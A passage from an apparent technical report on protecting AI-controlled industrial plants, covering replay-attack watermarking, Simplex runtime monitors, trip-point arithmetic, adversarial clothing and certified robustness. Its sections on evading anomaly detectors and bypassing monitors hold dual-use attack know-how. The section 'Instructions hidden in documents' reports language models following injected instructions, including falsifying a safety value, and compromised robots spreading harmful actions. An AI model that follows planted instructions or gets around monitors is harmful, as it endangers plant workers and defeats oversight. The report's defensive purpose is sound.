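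*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves that an attacker who falsifies sensor readings and wants to stay undetected can add essentially no distortion on average over time, as long as the actuators have not been compromised. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) describes a test on a robot controlled by camera images, in which the detector caught 29 of 30 replays with the test signal and none of 30 without it.

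The median delay before detection was 1.23 seconds. If the mobile machine had the same delay, it would travel about 2.5 metres at its normal speed before the replayed footage of an empty path was detected, and another metre while braking.

The test signal also disturbs the process, so a stronger signal improves detection but worsens control, as *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) explains. The detector must also allow for natural disturbances. In simulations of autonomous vehicles, Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues found that badly designed tests could not distinguish a sensor attack from wind (*Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems*, 2017). The method is designed only to detect an attack, according to *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020), so something else has to bring the plant to a safe state.

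A more serious limitation is that the attacker may already control the process controller. If that controller generates the test signal, the attacker knows the signal and can add the right pattern to the false readings. The method therefore protects a trustworthy controller from false sensors, but does little to protect a trip if the attacker has taken over the process controller. The safety system could generate its own test signal only if it could vary the heating or the feed, and a trip normally only shuts them off.

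### One transmitter for control and safety

Suppose the vessel's owner saves money by letting process control and the trip share one pressure transmitter. The pressure is 15 bar and the controller's set point is 16. An attacker freezes the reading at 15, so the controller keeps adding heat. If the pressure rises by half a bar a minute, it passes the trip point after five minutes and the rated pressure after ten, while the trip still receives a reading of 15.

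One false value has both created the danger and disabled the protection against it, without the attacker altering the controller, the model or the trip. With separate transmitters, freezing the control reading would still drive the pressure up, but the trip would act after five minutes. Comparing the two transmitters' readings, with an allowed difference of 0.5 bar, would have raised an alarm after one minute.

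Sharing a transmitter also undermines the reliability figures even without an attack. Control and trip were expected to fail together about once in 9,000 years, but only if their failures were independent. If, hypothetically, the shared transmitter sticks at a low reading once in 200 years, they fail together at least that often. A single shared transmitter probably could not meet IEC 61511's condition that the safety function survive a failure on the control side.

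Three shared transmitters are a better compromise. The controller uses the middle reading and the trip acts if any two readings are high, so one false reading affects neither. But an attacker who falsifies two readings defeats both. If all three signals pass through one device that the attacker can alter, the plant is no better protected than with a single transmitter. Giving the controller a one-way copy of the trip's own readings prevents an attack through such a shared device, but not errors at the sensors.

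If the owner insists on sharing, the mechanical pressure switch and the relief valve become much more important, because neither uses a transmitter's signal.

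## Runtime monitors and safe states: limiting what a compromised model can do

Even with an intact program and accurate readings, the trip protects people only if its limits cover everything a compromised controller could do (premise 3) and the plant can reach a safe state in time (premise 4). Engineers can check much of this with arithmetic if they assume the model will send the worst commands it can, instead of trying to predict its behavior.

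### The Simplex architecture

A runtime monitor is a simple, checkable component that overrides a complex controller when it nears a safety limit. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which Al-Eryani traces to Seto and colleagues and to Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment and update control software while it was running.

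The design has a high-performance controller, a safe controller and a monitor that switches between them. On the vessel, the high-performance controller is the optimising model, which nobody has to trust. The safe controller is simple enough for an engineer to verify, and might hold the pressure at 13 bar with ordinary feedback control. In each control cycle:

1. The model proposes settings for the feed and the heater.
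2. The monitor calculates the highest pressure the vessel could reach by the end of the cycle with those settings.
3. It checks whether the safe controller, taking over at that point, could still keep the pressure below 20 bar.
4. If so, the monitor passes the settings on. If not, it discards them and the safe controller takes over.

Step 3 checks whether the safe controller can still keep the vessel within its pressure rating, because it may be too late to do so even before the rating is exceeded. If the pressure is 19 bar and rising by 0.5 bar a second, and the safe controller needs 5 seconds to stop the rise, the pressure will reach 21.5 bar even if that controller takes over immediately.

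The monitor does not examine the model, so it treats a hijacked model and a badly trained one the same way. This is useful because testing before installation cannot cover every situation the model will encounter. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime enforcement as a practical complement to such testing, particularly while nobody can fully verify realistic systems with learned parts.

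*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience methods, lists Simplex as a defence for a controller that an attacker has already compromised, but notes that Simplex mainly protects the controller and its firmware. An attacker can bypass the monitor by commanding the valves through another route, feeding the monitor false readings, or altering it if it runs on the same hardware as the model.

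The owner also has to decide when the model gets control back. After a passing disturbance, the monitor can return control as soon as the pressure is well below the limit. But an attacker would push the pressure up again, so after several interventions in a day it is better to leave the safe controller in charge until somebody has examined the model.

The survey describes another defence, BFT++, for attacks in which a malicious input disables the main controller. A backup receives the same inputs after a delay, so it can discard the harmful one before processing it and then take over. The process changes slowly enough to tolerate the brief gap in control. If the pressure in the vessel cannot rise faster than 1 bar a second, it would rise by at most 1 bar during a one-second gap.

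### Monitors, trips and anomaly detectors

These three kinds of protection are easy to confuse because all of them watch the process:

| Component | What it checks | What it does | Cost of a needless response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | Whether the plant could still recover after the proposed command | Replaces the command and keeps the plant running, if it can | Some lost efficiency |
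| Trip | Whether a measured value has passed a fixed limit | Shuts the process down | Lost production until the restart |
| Anomaly detector | Whether readings depart from a learned pattern | Alerts people | Some of the operators' attention |

An anomaly detector may flag a harmless oddity and miss a dangerous condition that resembles normal operation. A runtime monitor's limit, by contrast, is derived from the plant's physics, so an engineer can recalculate it.

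CISA and its partners write that software safety thresholds can shift from set points to anomaly detection as an operator's processes mature. Anomaly detection could help find subtle faults, but replacing a fixed limit with a detector would remove a limit that an engineer can check. Adding the detector while keeping the limit would be safer.

The vessel should have both a monitor and a trip. The monitor handles most of the model's bad commands at little cost, and the trip protects people if the monitor fails or an attacker bypasses it.

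### A limit on how fast the pressure may rise

One way to write the monitor's rule is as a barrier condition. Let p be the pressure in bar and h = 20 − p the remaining margin. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy

dp/dt ≤ 0.2 × h per second.

The rule lowers the permitted rate of pressure rise as the vessel approaches its limit. At 15 bar the margin is 5 bar, so the pressure may rise by 1 bar a second. At 17.5 bar it may rise by 0.5 bar a second, and at 19 bar by 0.2 bar a second.

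If a compromised model always raises the pressure as fast as the rule allows, the margin shrinks as h(t) = h(0) × e^(−0.2t). Starting from 15 bar, the pressure reaches about 18.2 bar after 5 seconds, 19.3 after 10 and 19.9 after 20. It approaches 20 bar but never reaches it, whereas a steady rise of 1 bar a second would reach 20 bar in 5 seconds.

With a factor of 0.2, a vessel at the highest permitted rate is always 5 seconds from its limit. A smaller factor would give more warning but make the vessel slower to operate.

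The quantity h is a control barrier function only if some available command satisfies the condition at every pressure the vessel is allowed to reach. Suppose hot steel keeps the pressure rising by 0.3 bar a second for a while after the feed and heating are turned off. The condition permits that rate only up to 18.5 bar, and above that no command can satisfy it. The monitor therefore has to act earlier, using a stricter condition that accounts for the stored heat.

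The monitor also has to predict how much each command will raise the pressure. If the real rise is twice the predicted one, the vessel will approach its limit twice as fast as the rule allows.

### Where to put the trip point

The trip point needs a similar calculation. Suppose the pressure keeps rising for 5 seconds after it crosses the trip point. The transmitter and logic might take 1 second and the valve 3, and heat already in the vessel might raise the pressure for 1 more. If the pressure can rise at r bar per second, the highest acceptable trip point is 20 − 5r bar.

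The vessel's designer may have chosen the trip point used so far, 17.5 bar, for a feed valve that sticks open and raises the pressure by 0.5 bar a second. But an attacker who controls the model can open the feed and turn the heater to full power together. If this raises the pressure by 1 bar a second, the trip point has to be 15 bar. With the trip set at 17.5 bar, the pressure would peak at 22.5 bar even though the trip worked as designed. If the attacker can also make the transmitter read 0.5 bar low, the trip point has to be 14.5 bar.

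The designer's assumption was reasonable for faults. If the feed valve and the heater each fail at full output once in 10 years, independently, and each failure lasts an hour, the two failures overlap about once in 440,000 years. An attacker can drive both to full output at the same time with two commands. Limits based on failure rates may therefore be wrong for attacks, even when those rates are correct.

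Attackers are also collecting the information needed to find such combinations. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports Dragos' finding that several state-aligned groups shifted to mapping control loops in 2025, which includes copying plants' configuration and alarm files.

Few owners seem to have redone the calculation. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that only 23% of 330 professionals surveyed included cyber risks in hazard studies as part of their recovery planning, though some others may do so outside that planning. *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (Nozomi Networks, 2026) reports that 11.9% of respondents to a survey the company co-sponsored had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation.

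With a trip at 15 bar, a vessel that normally runs at 15 or 16 bar would have to run at perhaps 13 every day to guard against an attack that may never happen. The trip point has to allow for the fastest rise the equipment could produce next, whatever the current rate. A trip that also reacts to the rate of rise would let the vessel stay at 17 bar while the pressure is steady, but an attacker could wait at 17 bar and then apply full feed and heat. The trip would react at once, but the pressure would still reach 22 bar before it stopped rising.

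Other changes could allow the trip point to stay at 17.5 bar. A faster valve and less stored heat might cut the response to 2.5 seconds, which is fast enough if the pressure rises by 1 bar a second. The owner could instead fit a narrow orifice in the feed line and a smaller heater, so that together they cannot raise the pressure by more than 0.5 bar a second. This physical restriction is the better choice if the plant can tolerate slower start-ups, because nobody can remove it over a network. Relying on the monitor to block the combination is cheaper, but the trip would no longer protect people if an attacker got past the monitor.

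The list of limits also has to be complete. A pressure limit does not prevent steel from overheating, nor does it prevent damage that accumulates, such as metal fatigue from repeated pressure swings that stay below 17.5 bar.

### Tests of monitored controllers

Recent experiments suggest that a monitor can be fast enough and can handle learned controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) applies a Simplex design to a mobile robot's path-following controller, which was trained by imitation learning. The design has several safe controllers and calculates, while the robot is running, the conditions from which each could recover. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is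 under 10% of the control period. At the mobile machine's normal speed, the worst case would add about 8 millimetres to the stopping distance.

However, an attacker would look for the monitor's weakest point, and fault injection does not reproduce that search. Al-Eryani's work on phone networks considers an attacker who falsifies the monitor's measurements, and he knew of no earlier work on that problem in this architecture. Results from real plants under attack would be more convincing than either study.

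The case for a monitor depends less on such experiments than it would for a learned defence. If the calculation covers every command the model can send, nobody has to guess which commands an attacker will choose. Engineers still need experiments to check the calculation's assumptions, such as the 5-second response and the rate of 1 bar a second.

### When stopping is dangerous

Some processes have no safe state as simple as closing the vessel's feed and cutting its heat.

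Cutting the power to a whole plant can be dangerous if a chemical reaction there produces heat, because it also stops the cooling pumps. Suppose the reaction then warms by 2 °C a minute at first and becomes uncontrollable after a rise of 40 °C. Reactions speed up as they warm, and if this one doubles its rate with every 10 °C, the operators have less than 7 minutes, compared with 20 at a constant rate. In the safe state, the plant stops adding reactants and keeps cooling, perhaps for hours. The pumps, their power supply and their controls therefore also need protection, because an attacker could cause harm by turning them off.

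Shutting off ventilation can also be dangerous. If methane leaks at 1 cubic metre a minute into an enclosed space of 1,000 cubic metres with no fans running, it reaches about 5%, roughly the lowest concentration that can explode in air, after 50 minutes, and possibly sooner near the leak. A safety function that shuts off everything at the first sign of trouble would let the gas build up in this way. The fans have to keep running while the plant stops the source of the gas, removes anything that could ignite it and gets people out.

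Shutting down electricity or heat supply can endanger people outside the plant. Disconnecting a generator protects it, but in a snowstorm, as during the Polish attacks, it can leave customers without heat or power. The safe response is to disconnect the smallest part that removes the hazard, which takes more information and judgement than opening every breaker. Fuel supply has the same problem. TechRepublic's *Industrial Systems Under Siege* reports that a cyberattack in 2021 shut the Colonial Pipeline in the eastern United States for six days, leading to fuel shortages and a state of emergency affecting 17 states.

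These cases also limit what Simplex can offer. A safe controller often only has to halt the equipment, but for the reaction it would have to control the cooling for hours, which requires working sensors, pumps and power. Such a controller is also harder to verify than one that only performs a halt. The black-channel approach of stopping when messages fail to arrive is safe only for equipment that can safely stop. A cooling pump should probably keep running by default when it loses its signal.

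For such processes, premise 4 must require that the plant can both reach the safe state in time and stay there until people can restore normal control.

### Forced shutdowns

An attacker can shut down a plant by triggering its safety trip, without tampering with the trip itself. Help Net Security notes that a compromised AI connection could set off a trip by changing a set point faster than the process can absorb.

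*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) analyses this kind of attack on a simplified self-driving car. The car moves between states such as keeping its lane, slowing, passing and stopped. The attacker wants it to stop as soon as possible, and in each state has some chance of misleading its models into a chosen action. If the car's designers made it very sensitive to hazards, a minor false obstacle is enough to stop it. If they tuned it to drive around obstacles, the attacker needs a more elaborate deception. This is work in progress with assumed probabilities and no physical test, but the same trade-off exists for the vessel, where a trip at 15 bar protects people better than one at 17.5 bar but is easier to set off.

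Operators surveyed by Palo Alto Networks put the mean cost of unplanned downtime at $288,563 an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). At that rate, a day of downtime costs about $6.9 million. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and its survey covered large critical infrastructure operators, so a smaller plant would probably lose much less. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* calls the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover the most costly production shutdown in almost a decade.

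A monitor can make forced shutdowns rarer, so the owner is less tempted to bypass the trip. It can hold the vessel at 13 bar under the safe controller, so that an attack only reduces efficiency. Where stopping is dangerous, an attacker can hurt people by forcing a shutdown, so the protection has to keep needless stops rare as well as prevent dangerous operation.

Researchers have tried to reduce needless interventions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one so that fallbacks happen less often. The paper proposes closer cooperation between learned and safety components that interpret sensor data. Giving the model the safety limit adds little security risk, because an attacker can probably discover it anyway. But if the safety side relies on the model's output, a compromised model can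 influence the decision to override it.

### Human approval

CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds at which the plant stops using AI and returns to conventional systems, such as when the model's outputs fail to meet safety or performance requirements. When a model actively updates control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state that give a person a chance to intervene.

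A person can do this only if there is time. If pressure rises at 1 bar a second, the vessel goes from 15 bar to its limit in 5 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read an alarm. The agencies' warning that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice applies here, so an approval button cannot replace the monitor or the trip.

Operator approval is more realistic for slow decisions, such as a new set point every 10 minutes, but that is still 144 requests a day. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the operator sees one about every ten weeks and will probably have stopped reading the requests carefully by then. It makes more sense for the monitor to pass routine changes and send only unusual ones to a person. That person also needs a source of information other than the model and its screen. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors, voltage readings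 and their own senses.

The best argument for keeping people involved is that they can notice dangers no designer listed. An operator who hears an unfamiliar noise from a compressor can stop it even if every reading is within limits. The agencies worry that staff who rely on AI will lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so owners cannot assume that operators will still be able to catch such dangers after years of automatic operation.

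### Running the plant by hand

If an attack disables the central control systems as well as the model, people may have to run the process manually. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that only 15% of the 696 practitioners surveyed for SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) said they could safely keep their critical processes producing by hand for longer than two days. A further 34% thought they could manage this in part, while 40% had no answer.

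Security chiefs were far more confident than the practitioners. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if an attacker compromised all the office systems, and 62% were counting on temporary manual control. The chiefs were a smaller sample and answered a somewhat different question, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, the practitioners' answer deserves more weight because they would have to operate the valves. The chiefs also reported that only 58% of their exercises require plant managers, frontline engineers and operators to take part, compared with 83% for office IT security staff.

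Even a plant with a documented and exercised plan for running at reduced capacity or by hand during an attack may manage for only a few hours. In a 2023 SANS Institute survey, 56% of organisations had such a plan. Christopher found in 2025 that only a third of organisations tested or simulated recovery of their control systems, and that 16% never formally tested their resilience plans. Staffing is another weak point, since 68% of respondents in 2026 said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or create severe risk.

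Two days may also be too short. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* reports that the longest shutdown in the survey lasted a year.

The 15% figure concerns continued production without central control, so it does not mean that the other 85% of plants would become dangerous. A plant like the vessel's can simply stop. Switching from a model back to a conventional controller is also much easier than running by hand, if the owner has kept that controller working and the attacker has not reached it. The low figure matters most for safety at plants that supply heat or water, or that must keep a reaction cool. Some of these plants may be unable either to stop safely or to run by hand for long. For them, premise 4 depends on keeping at least one simple, separate controller out of the attacker's reach.

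## Adversarial inputs: data shaped to mislead a model

The vessel's trip compares one pressure with a fixed limit, so an attacker who cannot alter the trip has to give it a false reading. The mobile machine's stop depends on a model trained on images to recognize people, and an attacker can exploit whatever the model learned badly. Premise 5 requires the model to decide correctly even when an attacker does this.

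An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often slightly, to make a trained model give the answer they want. It exploits what a particular model has learned and may contain only accurate data, unlike a false measurement, which misleads anyone who reads it. For example, a person might walk in front of a mobile machine wearing a shirt whose printed pattern confuses the camera model. The camera works properly, and anyone looking at the picture would see the person, but the model reports a clear path. Keyed codes and protected wiring do not help, because nobody has tampered with the signal.

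The two can overlap. An intruder may falsify sensor readings and choose the false values so that a particular anomaly detector accepts them.

### How a small change crosses a decision boundary

A classification model divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each class. The border between two regions is a decision boundary, and an attacker needs to push an input just across it to change the model's answer.

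A very simple person detector could multiply every value in a picture by a learned weight, add up the results and report a person if the total is above zero. A colour picture of 416 by 416 pixels has 519,168 values, each between 0 and 1. If every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, a picture of a worker might score 1. An attacker who knows the weights changes every value by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the score. This is the smallest step in an ordinary digital picture, and nobody would see the difference. The score falls by 519,168 × 0.001 / 255, or about 2.04, so the detector no longer reports a person.

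Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically move the score by only 0.003, about 720 times less. Testing the model with ordinary camera noise would therefore reveal almost nothing about how it behaves under attack. Real detectors are far more complicated than this sum, but many behave roughly like it when the input changes only slightly.

An attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs. If a detector reads 26 sensors once and weights them equally, well-aimed changes move its score only about five times as far as random changes of the same size, so the attacker has to make each change larger than against a model with more inputs.

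### Evading anomaly detectors

Plant data also restrict attackers more than images do in other ways. Attackers usually control only some of the sensors or one of the controllers. Their false values have to fit the readings they cannot change, because physical laws connect them. For example, a tank's level cannot stay constant while water flows in and none flows out. Attackers also have to calculate each value before the next reading is due, and they cannot practise on the real detector without risking an alarm. However, their changes do not have to be invisible to the human eye, since nobody can tell at a glance whether a flow reading of 2.3 is odd.

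Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, tested how much an attacker can achieve within these restrictions. They used recorded data from a water treatment testbed and a neural network that predicts each reading from earlier ones and raises an alarm when the prediction errors grow. Such a detector is harder to deceive because every false reading also changes the network's next prediction. The attacker could still hide physical attacks on the plant, but needed to falsify an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors, or 3.74 of 26 when the detector also monitored the states of pumps and valves. In one case a single flow sensor was enough. However, the attacker in these tests knew the detector completely and could predict the process almost perfectly, which few real intruders could do.

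*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that does not require knowledge of the detector. The attacker watches the plant's data and trains a neural network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones, producing each false value within milliseconds. The paper also describes an attack that uses knowledge of the detector. On data from a water distribution system, falsifying 4 of 82 sensors cut the detector's recall, the share of attack data that it flags, from 0.68 to 0.12. Replaying old readings worked much worse. Unless the attacker could replace at least 95% of the readings, replay caused more alarms, because the recorded values no longer matched the untouched ones.

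Both attacks assume that the intruder can falsify the detector's copy of the data without changing what the controllers read. Zizzo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the intruder could not do this, so the same false readings had to damage the process and look normal to the detector. That work found no effective attack, even when the intruder had full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future states. Owners can apply this result by authenticating the link between controllers and detector, so that the detector receives the data the controllers act on. An intruder inside a controller could still sign false values with that controller's key.

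### A learned attack on a liquid-mixing plant

Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, built an attacker that mainly delays messages and falsifies very little. Their testbed, run by a Siemens controller, pumps liquids from two reservoirs into a mixing tank, and five kinds of neural network monitor it for intrusions. The attacker consists of two programs trained by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward. One sets when the interference starts and how long it lasts, and the other selects the messages to delay. The reward increases when the attack wears out valves or spoils the mixture, and decreases when it is conspicuous. The researchers trained the programs in a simulation and then tested them on the physical plant.

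The detectors' recall was between 0.84 and 0.99 against randomly delayed messages. The table shows results for the more cautious version of the learned attack. It also covers adversarial training, in which the defender retrains the detector on correctly labeled examples of the attack.

| What the attacker knew about the detectors | Recall | Recall after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about their design or inputs | 0.69 to 0.70 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
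| Some of it | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.43 to 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.001 or less | 0.05 to 0.07 |

Keeping the detector secret made more difference than retraining it. Adversarial training improved all five detectors, as Pasikhani and colleagues report. But against an attacker who knew nothing about the detector, almost all of the gain was a drop in false alarms, from about half of all alarms to about two-fifths. Secrecy is a fragile defence, however, because an intruder who can copy a plant's configuration files may be able to copy its detector too.

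The cautious attack made the process miss its set points by 3%, and a more aggressive version by 9%. Such errors can ruin a batch of medicine, but that is far less serious than a burst vessel. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to transfer best to blending, dosing and filtration, and less well to safety loops, where delays of milliseconds may be noticeable. The time limit on black-channel safety messages also makes the attack harder.

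### Several models in sequence

Many machines use more than one model, and an attacker can fool one to make another easier to fool. Choi and colleagues, whose self-driving car example illustrated forced shutdowns, show how to calculate the best attack for each of the car's states from the attacker's chances in each state and the car's normal behaviour. For example, the best attack while the car keeps its lane may depend on how easily false position data mislead a model that the car uses only when parking.

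The method is still untested, but the idea matters for the mobile machine. In an example with invented figures, one model judges whether people use an area and sets the machine's speed, and another detects people. An attacker can fool the person detector in 10% of attempts at low speed and 60% at high speed, when the machine gets fewer pictures of each person. If he also has a 50% chance of fooling the first model into allowing high speed, his overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%. Testing the person detector only at low speed would give a figure of 10%. A low speed limit that no model can raise would keep the risk at 10%.

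Choi and colleagues leave defence to future work and ask how designers might change the set of states itself to make a system more robust.

### Clothing that hides people from cameras

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) points out that early adversarial images contained changes too small to see, which nobody can make in the physical world. Researchers then printed visible patches for people to wear, and later covered whole garments with a pattern so that the attack works from every side.

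Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed one shirt and one pair of trousers and filmed two people wearing them while turning in circles. A common detector missed the wearer in 96% of the pictures. With any of nine defences added, it still missed the wearer in more than 64% of them. Several of these defences, which look for a suspicious patch and remove or weaken it, had worked well against small patches. Zhang and colleagues found that one defence gave no benefit when the patch was 1.5 times as wide and the attacker designed it to counter that defence.

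These percentages are for single pictures, and a detection is counted as missed if the model's box overlaps the person by half or less. A machine that only has to stop could act on a badly placed box, and on a detection in any one of many pictures. If each picture independently had a 65% chance of a miss, the model would miss the person in all of ten pictures only about 1% of the time. At 96%, it would do so two-thirds of the time. But successive pictures show the same clothes in nearly the same light and from nearly the same angle, so the misses are not independent, and the chance of missing the person in all ten is probably higher.

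Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, made a pattern that looks like ordinary camouflage. It hid the wearer from ten detectors in an average of 86% of simulated pictures. In the three examples they give, a pattern designed for one detector also worked on others in 63% to 97% of pictures, so an attacker may not need to know which model a machine uses. In the simulation, the pattern worked 96% of the time at 3 metres and 61% at 9 metres, although at 9 metres the detectors also missed 32% of people wearing a random camouflage pattern.

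The effect of distance is a problem for the mobile machine because it needs a metre to brake from its normal speed and depends most on detecting people close by. It is most likely to detect the wearer earlier, from farther away. A machine that slows down after one detection at 9 metres, and stays slow for a while even if it stops detecting the person, would make better use of that early detection than one that processes each image separately.

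An attacker who wears such clothes mainly endangers himself. To hurt somebody else, he has to get the victim to wear the pattern, perhaps by tampering with a delivery of work clothes. The owner can make this harder by issuing plain high-visibility clothing and checking it when it is delivered. Visitors, trespassers and anyone who buys a patterned jacket without knowing what it does are still a problem.

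### Instructions hidden in documents

Attackers can also mislead language models with text. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), these models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should process. A model may therefore follow an instruction that an attacker has placed in a document, an attack known as prompt injection.

Plants are starting to use such models for paperwork. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested five models on six industrial tasks, such as writing work orders from sensor logs and summarising the hazards in a chemical's safety data sheet. They inserted malicious instructions at the end of the user's request or inside the source document. Across 3,000 trials, 65% of all attacks and 57% of those hidden in documents succeeded.

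The weakest of the five models, a small open-weight one, followed the instructions in 90% of trials, and the best, a version of Claude Sonnet, in 11%. Most of the five were small or old, so the average probably overstates the risk with current models. Claude almost never followed instructions to ignore its task, but it followed 45% of those to replace a true value with a false one. Watson and colleagues suggest that a falsification looks like an ordinary correction, which users often request. They used invented documents and did not check whether the models' output was correct without an attack.

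On the vessel, hidden text in a supplier's document might falsely give the correct trip point as 25 bar. If an assistant copied that value into a work order, a technician with the right key and password might set the trip to 25 bar. The attacker would need no access to the network, and the key switch would not prevent the change, because an authorised person would be making it. The technician can catch the error by comparing the value with the approved safety specification, which no language model may edit. Watson and colleagues similarly recommend checking generated documents against more than one source.

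AI assistants that can take actions are riskier than those that only produce text. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes attacks on simulated teams of robots directed by language models, made through the robots' task instructions and what they perceive. One compromised robot could pass harmful actions on to others, sometimes while the team still finished its proper task. Giving each robot a separate call to the model reduced the spread, but an attack through the robots' shared memory got around this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* reviews the known defences and concludes that they reduce the risk but do not solve the problem in general. One of the more effective defences keeps outside text in a separate context that cannot change the model's instructions, but this makes it harder for the model to combine information from several sources.

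### What adversarial training can and cannot do

Adversarial training is the most direct defence for models that process sensor readings or pictures, but it prepares a model mainly for the attacks in its training set. One of the nine defended detectors in the clothing study was trained on pictures in which each pixel value was changed by at most 4/255. Its average precision, a score that combines missed and false detections, fell from 94% on simulated people in randomly patterned clothes to 6% on those in the adversarial clothes. An undefended detector fell from 89% to almost zero, so the training helped, but not enough to make the detector reliable.

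Combining methods gives somewhat better results. Pasikhani and colleagues merged the scores of three detectors and got an average recall of 0.33 across their attacks. Adding adversarial training and a reinforcement-learning detector raised it to 0.52, so the attacker still went unnoticed about half the time.

Every such figure applies only to the attacks tested. A better attack could lower it, as larger patches lowered the figures for patch defences.

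### Certified robustness

Certified defences avoid this dependence by proving that no change within a stated size can alter the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The most widely used one, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier. Instead of asking the model once, the defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the most common answer. If the model gives that answer to a noisy copy with probability p, the answer is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

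R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, below which a share p of the curve lies. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the radius R is about 0.58. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values, so this radius allows one value to change by 0.58, or four values by 0.29 each.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and the attacker's change moves the whole cloud. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the cloud's centre and the attacker pushes straight towards it. A push of 0.25 still leaves at least 91% of the copies with the right answer. A push of 0.58 moves the centre to the boundary, and the vote is tied.

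More noise gives a larger radius but makes the input harder to recognise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that smoothed models often perform poorly in practice because the underlying model cannot handle noise, and that training it on noisy data helps. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the answer is both right and certified to a given radius.

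Certification also takes a lot of computing, because the defender can only estimate p from samples. To be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.99, the defender needs the model to give the same answer on all of 688 noisy copies. To certify each of its 100 pictures a second this way, the mobile machine would have to run the model 68,800 times a second.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to a detector of attacks on computer networks, also with σ = 0.25. The detector resisted actual attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than its certificates guaranteed. Part of the gap arises because the attack tests excluded inputs that the detector had already misclassified. The rest suggests that certificates based on 200 noisy copies are cautious, which is good in a guarantee but understates the model's robustness.

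### Which attackers a certificate covers

The main objection to using such certificates in a plant is that they cover only small changes, while an intruder who can write to a sensor's signal can write any value. Suppose a detector reads ten pressures in bar. A radius of 0.58 covers an error of up to 0.58 bar in one reading or 0.18 bar in all ten. It does not cover the 4 bar change made by an intruder who reports 15 bar when the pressure is 19.

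Defenders of certificates reply that these guarantees still cover attacks from outside the network. If zones and gateways keep intruders away from the signals, the remaining attackers can act only on the physical surroundings, for example by warming a transmitter or shaking a pipe. Such interference can shift a reading by only a limited amount, which an engineer can often calculate. If that amount is within the certified radius, the detector's output will not change.

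The reply is sound for a handful of sensors, but for cameras nearly the opposite is true. Changing a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is already three times the radius. A patterned shirt fills thousands of pixels, so the certificate does not cover it. The certificate does cover invisible changes spread over the whole picture, but an attacker needs access to the signal to make them, and with that access could replace the picture altogether.

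Other certificates may suit plants better. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions of smoothing for attacks that change a limited number of inputs, and others for rotated or shifted pictures. A guarantee that holds when any one of ten readings is false by any amount would answer the objection for an intruder who controls a single transmitter. It would help little against adversarial clothing, which covers most of what the camera can see of a person.

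### A second kind of sensor

For the mobile machine, a sensor that works on a different principle is more promising. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. It still runs software, but it doesn't use a learned model of a person that a pattern could exploit. Suppose the machine stops if either the camera or the scanner detects something, the camera misses a person in adversarial clothing 96% of the time, and the scanner misses a person 1% of the time, whatever they wear. If the misses are independent, both sensors fail in just under 1% of cases, so almost all of the protection comes from the scanner.

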